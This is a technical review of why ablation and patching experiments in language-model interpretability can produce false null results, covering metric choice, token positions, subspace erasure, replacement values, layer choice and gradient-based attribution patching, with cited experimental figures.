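Most experiments report the average over many prompts, so effects of +1 and −1 on the logit difference in two halves of the prompts average to zero. Other metrics can still detect these effects. Suppose there are two possible answers and the normal logit difference is 4 on every prompt. The probability of the right answer then falls by about 0.009 on average, because when that probability is already near 1, lowering the logit difference by 1 reduces it more than raising the logit difference by 1 increases it. The average KL divergence is about 0.01 nats. KL divergence can't cancel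 across prompts because it is never negative.

An average can also dilute an effect without any cancellation. If a component lowers the logit difference by 3 on 2% of prompts and does nothing on the rest, its average effect is 0.06, which is below many thresholds even though the component may be essential for a particular kind of prompt. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't increase the average effect.

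### Probability and logit difference in GPT-2

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of metric changes the conclusions of real patching experiments. One of their tasks was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted each prompt by replacing its subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", and then copied MLP outputs from the clean run into the corrupted one, five adjacent layers at a time. They patched each token position in turn and measured how far each patch restored the right answer.

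Meng and colleagues had earlier located the recall of facts at the last token of the subject. Measured by probability, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens. Measured by logit difference, it was only 1.22 times. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the subject instead, the ratio was 1.74 under probability and 0.77 under logit difference, so the two metrics disagreed about which tokens had the larger effect. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

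Nobody knows the true ratio, so this experiment can't establish which metric is right. Neither metric gave a null result, so the experiment also only compares larger effects with smaller ones. But a researcher who applied a threshold to the probabilities would be more likely to discard the middle tokens.

In the same paper, the probability metric missed a real effect from one of the two negative name mover heads in the indirect object circuit, which work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda corrupted 500 prompts by changing the second occurrence of the subject to the other name, restored one head at a time from the clean run, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Logit difference detected both negative heads by the same criterion.

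The metric missed the head because probability can't fall below zero. In the corrupted runs, the original right answer already had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The cut-off for detection was −0.027, close to that limit, and the missed head scored −0.022.

Zhang and Nanda then used a stronger corruption that replaced all the names with unrelated ones. The average probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both negative heads, while logit difference still detected them. With random noise as the corruption, the average probability was 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads. They therefore recommend against using probability as a metric in general.

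Their experiments copied activations only from clean runs into corrupted ones. In an ordinary ablation, the equivalent problem would occur at the top of the probability scale. If the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, removing a harmful head can't raise that probability by more than 0.01. The logit difference has no upper or lower limit, and log probability has only an upper limit.

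### The case for KL divergence, and its limits

Conmy and colleagues use KL divergence in ACDC partly because it applies to any next-token prediction task, without anyone having to choose a right and a wrong answer in advance. It also reaches its minimum only when the circuit reproduces the full model's output. A circuit's logit difference can be higher or lower than the model's, so an algorithm that maximises logit difference may improve the score while moving the circuit away from the model's behaviour.

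"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" describes two attempts to fix the problem with the logit difference. The first rewarded circuits for matching the model's value instead of exceeding it, but this made ACDC unstable, because a matching rule deletes components when the value is above the model's that it would keep when the value is below. In an early version that maximised the logit difference, the value ranged between 1.5 and 5.0 within one run, compared with 3.55 for the manually identified circuit. The second attempt deleted an edge only if removing it caused a small change in either direction. In principle this should keep the negative heads, but on the indirect object task it recovered the known circuit even less well than maximising the logit difference.

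To compare the metrics, Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC distinguished the edges of manually identified circuits from other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect object task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On the task of completing a range of years, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. But a gradient-based method for ranking components did better with the logit difference on the indirect object task, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.79 for KL divergence. The manual circuits may contain errors. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried, but decline to draw general conclusions about which metric is best.

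ACDC may have needed very small thresholds to find the negative heads, even with KL divergence, because of the order in which it deletes edges. If it has already removed edges that support the right answer, removing an edge from a negative head moves the output back towards the full model's. The KL divergence then falls, so ACDC deletes the edge.

KL divergence is also insensitive to small changes. If an ablation changes each word's logit by a small amount δ(v), then approximately

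KL ≈ ½ Var(δ)

where the variance weights each word by its normal probability. The divergence therefore shrinks with the square of the change. In the three-word example, lowering both names by 0.2 instead of 2 makes the change ten times smaller and the KL divergence nearly 180 times smaller, at about 0.0009 nats. The fall in log probability is only about 25 times smaller. A divergence of 0.0009 is within the range of thresholds that Makou and colleagues used for ACDC, so the algorithm could keep or discard an edge with this effect depending on the threshold.

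In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved the residual stream of GPT-2 small towards another activation in 100 small steps, near the start of the network. They measured the effect of each step with KL divergence, which stayed almost flat at first and then rose sharply. They saw the same shape when they made the changes just before the model calculates its logits, where no later layer could have absorbed them. The flat part may therefore come from the metric or the softmax function rather than the network.

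The L2 (straight-line) distance between the normal and altered activations after the final layer increased steadily before the sharp rise in KL divergence. The early steps did have an effect inside the model, but the KL divergence made it hard to see.

But the metric can't explain all of the flatness, because the L2 distance also rose slowly at first and then sharply. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, a 2024 report by Heimersheim and Mendel, had described the same pattern and suggested that the model might be correcting small errors. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) also reports large regions of the residual stream where the outputs are very similar. Ablating one neuron or one sparse feature may change the activations too little to leave such a region. Any output metric would then give a null result, which would be correct for a change of that size.

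### The token at which the effect is read

Researchers have to choose a token position before calculating any of these metrics. For the indirect object task, the obvious choice is the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. A sparse feature may be active at many tokens in ordinary text, so the choice is less obvious. Researchers usually ablate the feature where it is most active and measure the output at the same token.

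Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, argues that this convention affects the result. The most active token depends on the sparse autoencoder that defines the feature, so two autoencoders trained on the same model may lead to measurements at different tokens. To test this, he trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. All six started from the same initial values, so each feature had a counterpart in the other autoencoders, and most differed in a single training choice. He then removed one feature at a time from the residual stream and measured the KL divergence.

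For any two of the six autoencoders, the most active token was the same for only 13.9% of features. Choosing at random among the tokens where each feature was active would have given 3.5%. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 text sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because more text supplied more candidate tokens. For autoencoders released by Google, the most active token was the same for 30% to 48% of matched features, depending on the pair.

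Noël next measured all six autoencoders at a common set of tokens. Under the usual convention, differences between autoencoders on particular features had appeared to account for 7.6% of the variation in measured effects. At common tokens, this share was indistinguishable from zero. In a second model, Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% when the tokens were chosen differently. Common tokens were available for only about half of the features in the first model and a third in the second, and both models belong to the same family, so the size of the correction may differ for other features and models.

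For null results, the variation between tokens matters more than the disagreement between autoencoders. In Noël's first analysis, which used the smallest text sample, 67.4% of all variation in measured effects was between different tokens for the same feature. Position in the text and strength of activation explained almost none of it. A researcher therefore can't use them to predict where a feature will have its largest effect, and a null result at the most active token is only weak evidence that the feature has no effect at other tokens.

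The size of the intervention also varies between features, because removing a feature changes the residual stream by an amount that depends on how active the feature was. Noël found that this change was about four times larger for the most frequently active tenth of features than for the rarest tenth. In raw KL divergence, removing the rarest features had about 0.7 times the effect of removing comparable features in an untrained autoencoder. After he divided each effect by the size of the change, the ratio was about 1.7. Dividing by size is only a rough correction, since KL divergence isn't proportional to the size of a small change, but the reversal shows that a small raw effect may be partly due to a small intervention.

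Noël also counted how often an ablation changed the model's top answer, which happened in only 1.7% to 11.0% of cases. At the lowest rate, there is a 42% chance that 50 independent readings would include no changed answers. A count of changed answers therefore has less statistical power than a graded readout such as KL divergence.

In a related test, Noël compared several readouts with how strongly each feature writes directly to the logits. The correlation was 0.30 for KL divergence and 0.10 for flipped answers. He suspects that saturation explains part of the gap, because once an answer has flipped, a stronger effect can't flip it again. But flips were so rare that he couldn't separate this explanation from low statistical power. He recommends reporting both readouts.

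Noël's data also show how easily effects can cancel. In 46% of measurements, removing a feature made the model's original top answer more likely. The typical signed change for a feature was near zero, and the signed change had a correlation of only 0.02 with the feature's direct writing to the logits. When he used the absolute size of the change instead, the correlation was 0.23.

### More sensitive readouts and their costs

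Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several metrics for every experiment, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but recommend also checking each answer's logit separately. In a corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that broadly damages the model can lower that answer's logit, which raises the logit difference and looks like a recovery. Such damage could also offset a real loss and produce a null result.

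A researcher who suspects that the metric is too narrow can compare the full output distributions. This comparison detects changes in words that nobody thought to include in the metric, such as "the" in the three-word example. However, it also detects changes unrelated to the task, and KL divergence alone doesn't show which words changed. In Noël's results, the most influential feature simply promoted the letter "k", and its effect was 12 times that of the next feature. The researcher has to look at the individual words to interpret a result like that.

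Reporting the effect on each prompt separately avoids the cancellation and dilution that averaging causes. A plot of all the effects would distinguish a component that does nothing from one that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half. Looking at many prompts separately also makes it easier to find a pattern by chance, so a researcher who notices an effect on one type of prompt should test it again on new prompts of that type. Averaging absolute values is simpler, but it makes irrelevant fluctuations accumulate instead of cancelling.

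Some components store information that the model uses only at later tokens, so measuring the output only at the ablated token would miss their effect. Measuring it at later tokens too takes little extra computation, because one run over a fixed text gives the output at every token. If the model instead writes its own continuation, the texts with and without the ablation may diverge after one different word, which makes it hard to tell which later differences come directly from the ablation.

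How much of an ablation's effect reaches later tokens depends on the layer. Noël measured the KL divergence three tokens after an ablation as a fraction of the divergence at the ablated token. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this ratio was 0.38 for features in layer 5 and 0.36 in layer 12, but only 0.08 in layer 19 and 0.02 in layer 24. Within one run, a component can affect later tokens only through attention heads in the layers above it, and a late component has few of those. This may explain the decline, but Noël considers the mechanism unproven because his specific predictions for the rate of decline failed. A null result at a later token is therefore weaker evidence of no causal effect for a late component than for an early one.

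Measuring internal activations can also reveal effects that the output misses, as in Mueller's succession case. *Activation plateaus* describes an experiment on GPT-2 Large that recorded every layer after the altered one. The flat response to small changes emerged gradually across those layers, so a measurement soon after the ablation is more likely to detect an effect that later layers suppress. However, the researcher has to know where to measure, and a change inside the network may not affect the model's behavior.

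A more sensitive readout also registers trivial disturbances. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved an activation towards another real activation, the L2 distance rose most steeply after 41 steps on average, compared with 52 steps when they moved it towards a random point with similar overall statistics. The random changes needed to be only moderately larger to have a comparable effect, so a nonzero distance does not by itself show that the ablated component carried anything the model uses.

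## Interventions that leave the information in place

Even a perfectly sensitive readout will show no effect if the ablation didn't remove the target information. The layer may hold other copies of it, or the replacement value may contain it. The intervention may also come after the model has already used the information.

### Deleting one direction

Researchers often look for a variable inside a network with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the variable from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The weights define a direction in activation space. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation, the usual ablation replaces h with

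h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Ablating the direction ŵ sets the activation's component along ŵ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then performs as well as before, it may still use the variable, because the rest of the activation may still encode it.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that this doesn't follow, because the variable is usually still there. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on h′ can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the rest of the network reads the second coordinate, its performance doesn't change, even though it depends entirely on y. If it reads the first, its performance collapses while y is still available in the layer.

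Jiang checked for such copies in small models with four layers and activations of 128 numbers. The models included transformers and Mamba, which carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention. In the Parity task, a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the S₃ task, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements, and in the Dyck task, it counts how many brackets are open.

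In the last layer of a Mamba model trained on Parity, a probe read the parity with 0.987 accuracy. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe trained on the altered activations scored 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy.

This refit check requires only one extra probe. If the new probe succeeds, a null result doesn't show that the model can do without the variable. Jiang adds that a large drop doesn't show that the model needs the variable either. On the bracket task, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy when the direction was deleted, even though the count remained fully readable. But a large drop does prove that the output causally depends on the deleted direction.

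### Erasing a subspace

If a layer holds many copies of a variable, a researcher has to find and delete them all. Jiang does this with iterative nullspace projection, a procedure that Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the variable from the layer's activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its direction too.
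4. Continue until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of deleted directions reaches a preset limit.
5. Delete all the collected directions together while the model runs, and measure its accuracy on the task.

In the example with two copies, the first round removes one coordinate, the second removes the other, and a third probe finds nothing. Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compares each result with the result of deleting the same number of random directions.

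Jiang reports the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's above-chance accuracy, so a drop of 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. On Parity and S₃, deleting one direction caused a drop of between 0 and 0.049. Erasing the whole subspace caused a drop of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.039.

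Even without the erasure result, we can tell that the small drops were false nulls. On both tasks the best probe was in the last layer, and a model computes its answer at each position from that layer's output alone. A model that solves Parity must therefore read the parity from the last layer, yet deleting one direction there barely affected the model. However, an appendix to the same paper gives single-direction drops on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. These figures are hard to reconcile with a maximum of 4.9%, so the contrast may be smaller than it appears.

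For the same reason, the large drops from erasure on these two tasks are unsurprising, since any method that removes the answer from the last layer must hurt performance. The bracket task is more informative because Jiang erased the count from earlier layers. Jiang could not erase it completely within the limit of 100 directions, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 also did serious damage. But erasing only 32 directions in the transformer's first layer lowered performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

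The exception among the ten combinations was Mamba on Parity, where the average drop was 0.46 and varied widely between training runs. In one run, the procedure needed only 23 directions to bring a new probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the model lost no accuracy. Every other complete linear erasure in the study reduced accuracy, so this run is the best candidate for a real null.

Even this null result supports only the narrow conclusion that the model may well not have needed the 23 deleted directions. The model did need the parity, and the erased layer was its last, so if it still gave the right answers, that layer's output must have carried the parity in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. Jiang also cautions that, with four training runs, this combination isn't clearly outside the normal spread of results.

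The procedure removes only what a linear probe can read. Jiang found that a small neural network used as a probe did little better than a linear one in the layers that mattered most, but that comparison used intact activations, so it doesn't show what nonlinear computation could recover after the erasure.

The method is also harder to complete in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and deleted up to 256 directions from their 768-dimensional activations. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. On Parity, the partial erasure still lowered performance by 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces, and a complete erasure might lower it further. If these drops had been close to zero, they would have been impossible to interpret, because readable copies of the information remained.

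An ablation can also remove almost nothing, as happened in the pretrained Mamba model. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same spread before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale then gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In this model, activations varied about as much along the probe's direction as along a random one, and deleting the probe's direction worsened performance by only 0.0002. Jiang therefore interprets a single-direction result only if the probe's direction accounts for at least three times as much of the variation as a random direction.

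### What a replacement value keeps

Similar problems arise when a researcher replaces the output of a whole component. We can write that output on a prompt x as

A(x) = c + v(x)

where c is the average over the reference prompts and v(x) is the part that varies. Zero ablation removes both parts, but mean ablation removes only v(x). If a component gives the same output on every prompt, v(x) is zero and mean ablation changes nothing, however much later layers rely on c. Resample ablation fails in the same way, because every other prompt supplies the same output.

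Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer that calculates, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". A compiler produced its weights from a hand-written program, so its mechanism is known exactly. One edge in the model matters only because it carries token positions. These are the same for every input, so resampling the edge has no effect, whereas zero ablation removes information the model needs.

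Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit when they tested three automated methods, all of which used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared the results of all three with the edges that matter under resampling. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Patching from a paired prompt can keep even more of the information. If the two prompts differ by only a name or two, the replacement value still contains whatever the component computed from the rest of the sentence. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the original prompt. For this reason, the duplicate token heads in the indirect object circuit looked unimportant when the replacement sentences repeated a different name at the same position.

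Mean ablation can also give an average effect of zero even if the component is the only reason that the readout differs between prompts. Suppose that the readout is a fixed weighted sum of the residual stream, with weights w, and that the component affects it only by adding to that stream. Replacing A(x) with c then changes the readout by −w · v(x), where v(x) = A(x) − c. Because v(x) averages to zero over the reference prompts, the effect does too if the researcher measures it on those prompts. Averaging the absolute size of the change would reveal the effect.

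Zero ablation has a different weakness, which is that a component can convey information by staying close to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a useful way to compare replacement values. Take a single unit with activation a on one prompt and b on a partner prompt, and let m be the midpoint between them. A replacement value r then has the dose

λ = 2(r − m)/(a − b)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 is neutral between the two. Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint happens to be zero, as these invented examples show:

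| Activation on the prompt | Activation on its partner | Dose under zero ablation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Neutral between the two prompts |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | Overshoots the partner's value |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Doubles the original signal |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | Changes almost nothing |

Zero ablation would probably give a null result for the last unit, although its activation clearly distinguishes the two prompts. According to the paper, units that specialise in a task rarely rest at zero. Mean ablation has the same problem whenever the mean is far from the midpoint.

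### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to separate two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, and it is the harm the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is harm from false information in the replacement. This information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or conflict with the outputs of other components and so push later layers into states that never occurred in training.

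To reduce spoofing, they choose the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E over x of L(M(x; A ← a), M(x))

L is a loss, such as the KL divergence, that measures how far the ablated model's output is from the normal output. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean.

No total ablation, meaning one whose replacement value is independent of the prompt, can give a lower average loss than replacing with the best constant. If the replacement is drawn at random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from the individual constants it might take. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, so the best constant does at least as well.

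On the indirect object task, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. Li and Janson attribute the additional loss from the other three methods to spoofing.

A result of zero under optimal ablation therefore means that some constant can replace the component's output on these prompts. The component may still be active, and its output may still matter. For example, if a head always writes the same signal that a name should come next, gradient descent can find that signal and use it as the constant.

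Optimal ablation is by design the least sensitive of the total ablations. If mean ablation leaves every output unchanged, optimal ablation must also give an effect of zero. It can show that an apparent effect was due to spoofing, but it can't detect an effect that mean ablation missed.

The search for the constant is also imperfect, which affects positive results more than null ones. If gradient descent finds a constant that leaves the output unchanged, the null result holds for the prompts used. A positive loss may only mean that the search stopped before finding one. The constant is also worth testing on new prompts, since it may work only on the ones used to find it.

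### When replacement values disagree

The choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference in many experiments. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their comparison of circuits across several tasks and models with mean ablation, and their conclusions held.

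Agreement between zero ablation and mean ablation is weaker confirmation than it seems if the component's average output is close to zero, because the two methods then insert nearly the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods in several language models. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, average activations were tiny and the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999. In GPT-2, where average activations are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

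Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree about whether an effect exists. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find which attention head drives the feature, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences that each ended with a repeated token. Zero ablation of head 3 lowered the feature's activation by 57%, but mean ablation of it raised the activation by 7%.

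The researcher concluded that the 57% drop was the artefact, because no head had output exactly zero during training. This is plausible, but both measurements could be accurate. Zero ablation removes the head's average output and mean ablation keeps it, so the difference between the results suggests that the average output supports the feature. How to interpret this depends on what that average contains.

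If head 3 writes much the same thing on all text, its average output is only a fixed offset, and the 57% drop would be misleading as evidence that the head detects repetition. But every test sequence contained a repeat, so the average may include the signal that a repeat has occurred. Mean ablation would then have left that signal in place, and the 7% result would be misleading instead. How much of the signal remains depends on whether the average covers only the final token or the whole sequence, because the repeat is complete only at the end.

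The 7% is also hard to trust because a feature's activation is close to a fixed weighted sum of the residual stream, so mean ablation should produce an average change near zero if the mean is taken over the same tokens. Consistent with this, no head in the layer changed the feature by more than about 14% under mean ablation. However, ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% under both methods, so mean ablation could detect some effects in this experiment.

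Taking the average from matched sequences without a repeat would help settle the question. If the feature then fell sharply, head 3 would be carrying information about repetition. If it stayed the same, the 57% drop would probably be due to the missing offset. The experiment didn't include this test, so we can't say which figure is the artefact.

The choice of method also affects judgements about whole circuits. The indirect object circuit originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they ablated whole heads or single edges. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which would mean that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every token position was ablated than when only some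 were.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if researchers take that behavior as given. This is reasonable advice about what to measure, but zero ablation may still measure it badly because of spoofing.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in a test that kept only the components the paper's method had identified and replaced all the others. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation but only 3% under resampling. This is partly because zero ablation also removes components that work against the prediction, which can raise its logit above the normal level. A good score under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that the removed components don't matter.

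### Intervening in the wrong place

A researcher can choose a suitable replacement value and still put it in the wrong place. Software for different architectures sometimes uses similar names for different quantities. A Mamba block, for example, returns its own output separately from the residual stream, and the stream it returns doesn't yet include that output. Jiang found that this incomplete stream differed substantially from the full one, especially near the start and end of the network. An earlier analysis had suggested that pretrained Mamba had no layer where deleting the probe's direction did much damage, but the ablation had altered a different quantity from the one the probe read.

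After correcting this, Jiang found a large effect on the bracket task in layer 19 of the 24-layer model, counting from 0. Deleting the probe's direction there reduced above-chance accuracy by 46%. In layer 23, where the probe was most accurate, the same intervention reduced it by only 0.67%. Researchers who test only the layer with the best probe could therefore miss the effect. Neither figure shows whether the model needs the bracket count, since deleting a single direction leaves copies of the count behind.

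An intervention can also come after the model has used the information. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied how chat models decide to refuse harmful requests. One experiment patched activations to remove the harmful content and measured the change in refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was −0.12 at layer 8, −0.11 at layer 12 and −0.20 at layer 14, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. At layer 16 it was only −0.014.

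Reblitz-Richardson reads this as evidence that Llama's decision is already fixed by layer 16. For instance, attention heads may have copied the relevant information to another token by then, so changing it at the original token no longer has an effect. In OLMo-3-7B, another language model, the same kind of patch still had an effect of −0.62 at layer 16, so layer 16 isn't too late in every model.

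The choice of layer had already produced a misleading comparison. At layer 16, adding harmful content seemed to affect Llama's refusals much more than removing it did, and OLMo didn't show this pattern. On Reblitz-Richardson's measure of this asymmetry, the two models differed by 1.03. With both models measured at layer 12, the difference shrank to 0.26, and Llama's asymmetry was no longer distinguishable from zero.

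Saturation could also explain weak effects in Llama. In a related experiment, the model already refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and patching changed its refusals erratically. The same patch consistently changed the model's moral judgement of the requests, so the patch worked. But saturation doesn't easily explain the result at layer 16, because removing harmful content at earlier layers clearly affected refusal. The size of that effect is uncertain, since a fuller run at layer 12 gave −0.57 instead of −0.11.

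A sweep across layers is an easy test that can reveal this kind of false null. If a patch works at several early layers but not at later ones, the model probably depends on the information but no longer reads it from that location by the later layers. Patching the token where the answer forms at a later layer would test whether the information has moved there.

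## Null results from gradient estimates of ablation

Sweeping across layers and token positions multiplies the number of ablations, and each exact ablation needs its own model run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. At this scale, researchers usually estimate the effect of each ablation from a gradient, as Mueller did for nearly 600,000 features in the succession case. A null result may then mean only that the estimate is close to zero, even though the actual ablation would have a large effect.

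### Attribution patching

The usual method is attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a + δ its activation on the corrupted prompt. If m(a) is the readout as a function of that activation, the exact effect of the patch is

Δ = m(a + δ) − m(a)

Here a negative effect means that the patch lowered the readout. Taylor's theorem expands the difference as

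Δ = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

The gradient g contains the slope of the readout with respect to each number in the activation. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how those slopes change as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = g · δ

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives δ for every component, and one backward pass through the clean run gives every gradient. These three passes replace a separate run for each component.

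The estimate is exact when the readout is a straight-line function of the activation. If δ is zero, the estimate and the exact effect are both zero. But the estimate can also be zero when the exact effect is large, either because the readout is flat around the normal activation or because positive and negative contributions cancel. In the earlier example of two neurons that each keep B close to 1, switching one off lowers B by 0.0067, but the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.000003.

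The accuracy of gradient estimates depends on the type of component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a median error in Pythia-410M of about 4% for attention heads and 45% for the whole residual stream. For MLP neurons, the error was 35% when patching the input to the neuron's activation function and 4% when patching its output. An activation function is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so the gradient at the input can miss the effect of a patch that switches the neuron on. When the output is patched, δ already includes the change from switching the neuron on.

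The approximation also tends to be more accurate near the output, where a change passes through less of the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched the entire last state before the logits in thirteen models. Their first-order estimates, which used the gradient halfway between the original and replacement states, had a median error of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

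Accurate gradient estimates in one model are weak evidence that the estimates will be accurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects (r = 0.089, p = 0.49) in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. For most types of input change, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

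### Attention saturation

The softmax in an attention head turns each token's score into a weight. If that weight is α, its slope with respect to the token's own score is α(1 − α). For a weight of 0.001, the slope is about 0.001, so the gradient predicts that raising the score by 8 adds only 0.008 to the weight. The true weight rises to about 0.75:

| Increase in score | Weight predicted from the gradient | Actual weight |
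|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.75 |

As Tanyel and Ayvaz show, a small weight α becomes large only once the score has risen by about ln(1/α), which is 6.9 here. If moving all the head's attention to this token would raise the logit difference by 4, the patch raises it by about 3, but the estimate is only 0.03, which many thresholds would exclude. The estimate is also too small when a weight close to 1 collapses. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids the similar saturation of output probabilities, but it doesn't prevent saturation inside an attention head.

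The score comes from comparing two vectors, a query from the token that is reading and a key from the token it may read. Kramár and colleagues treat queries and keys as separate components and correct their estimates as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the queries and keys.
2. Put the corrupted query or key into the clean attention calculation, and compute the new attention weights exactly.
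3. Multiply the change in those weights by the gradient of the readout with respect to the weights.

In the example, this gives the correct change in the weight, about 0.75, and only the steps after the softmax are approximated. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two runs of the model.

To test for false negatives, they also measured exact effects in Pythia-12B. In the clean prompt, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the corrupted prompt used Beijing instead. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large exact effects far too low. The patch had often changed their attention weights considerably, which suggests saturation. Recomputing the attention weights removed most of the false negatives among the attention components.

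A more general remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted states. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version for edges called EAP-IG, which gradually moves the prompt's embeddings from one input to the other. This changes every component at once, so the result no longer estimates the effect of patching one edge alone. Averaging separately for each component avoids this problem, but Zhang and Wang estimate that doing so for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

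### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +5.0 on the readout and an indirect effect, through later components, of −4.5, so the true total is +0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true total.

Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop for this problem. For each layer in turn, they set the gradient through its output to zero and recalculate every estimate. Zeroing the gradient is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. They then average the absolute values of the estimates and rescale the result, because dropping the layer that contains a component removes that component's effect.

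If the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 5.0. In a model with 36 layers, the final GradDrop score is about 0.19. This is still below the true value of 0.5 but nearly four times the ordinary estimate, so the component is more likely to be selected for exact testing. GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer.

In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that were the worst false negatives. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect. These ratios are good evidence of cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its estimate must have failed for another reason, possibly cancellation between two indirect routes. Cancellation varied from prompt to prompt, and GradDrop helped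 less when the estimates were averaged over many prompts.

AtP* combines GradDrop with the attention correction. Kramár and colleagues use it to rank components, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. The exact patching exposes false positives but leaves false negatives at the bottom of the list. In their tests on single prompt pairs, finding 90% of the most important components took much less compute than finding all of them, which suggests that AtP* badly misjudged only a small minority. They evaluated ranks, not the sizes of the estimates, so their results are less informative for researchers who apply a fixed threshold.

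### Bounding what the estimate missed

AtP* also includes a diagnostic for components that have not been patched exactly. The researcher patches a random subset of components together, records the effect, and repeats this with many subsets. Each component's estimated contribution is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't.

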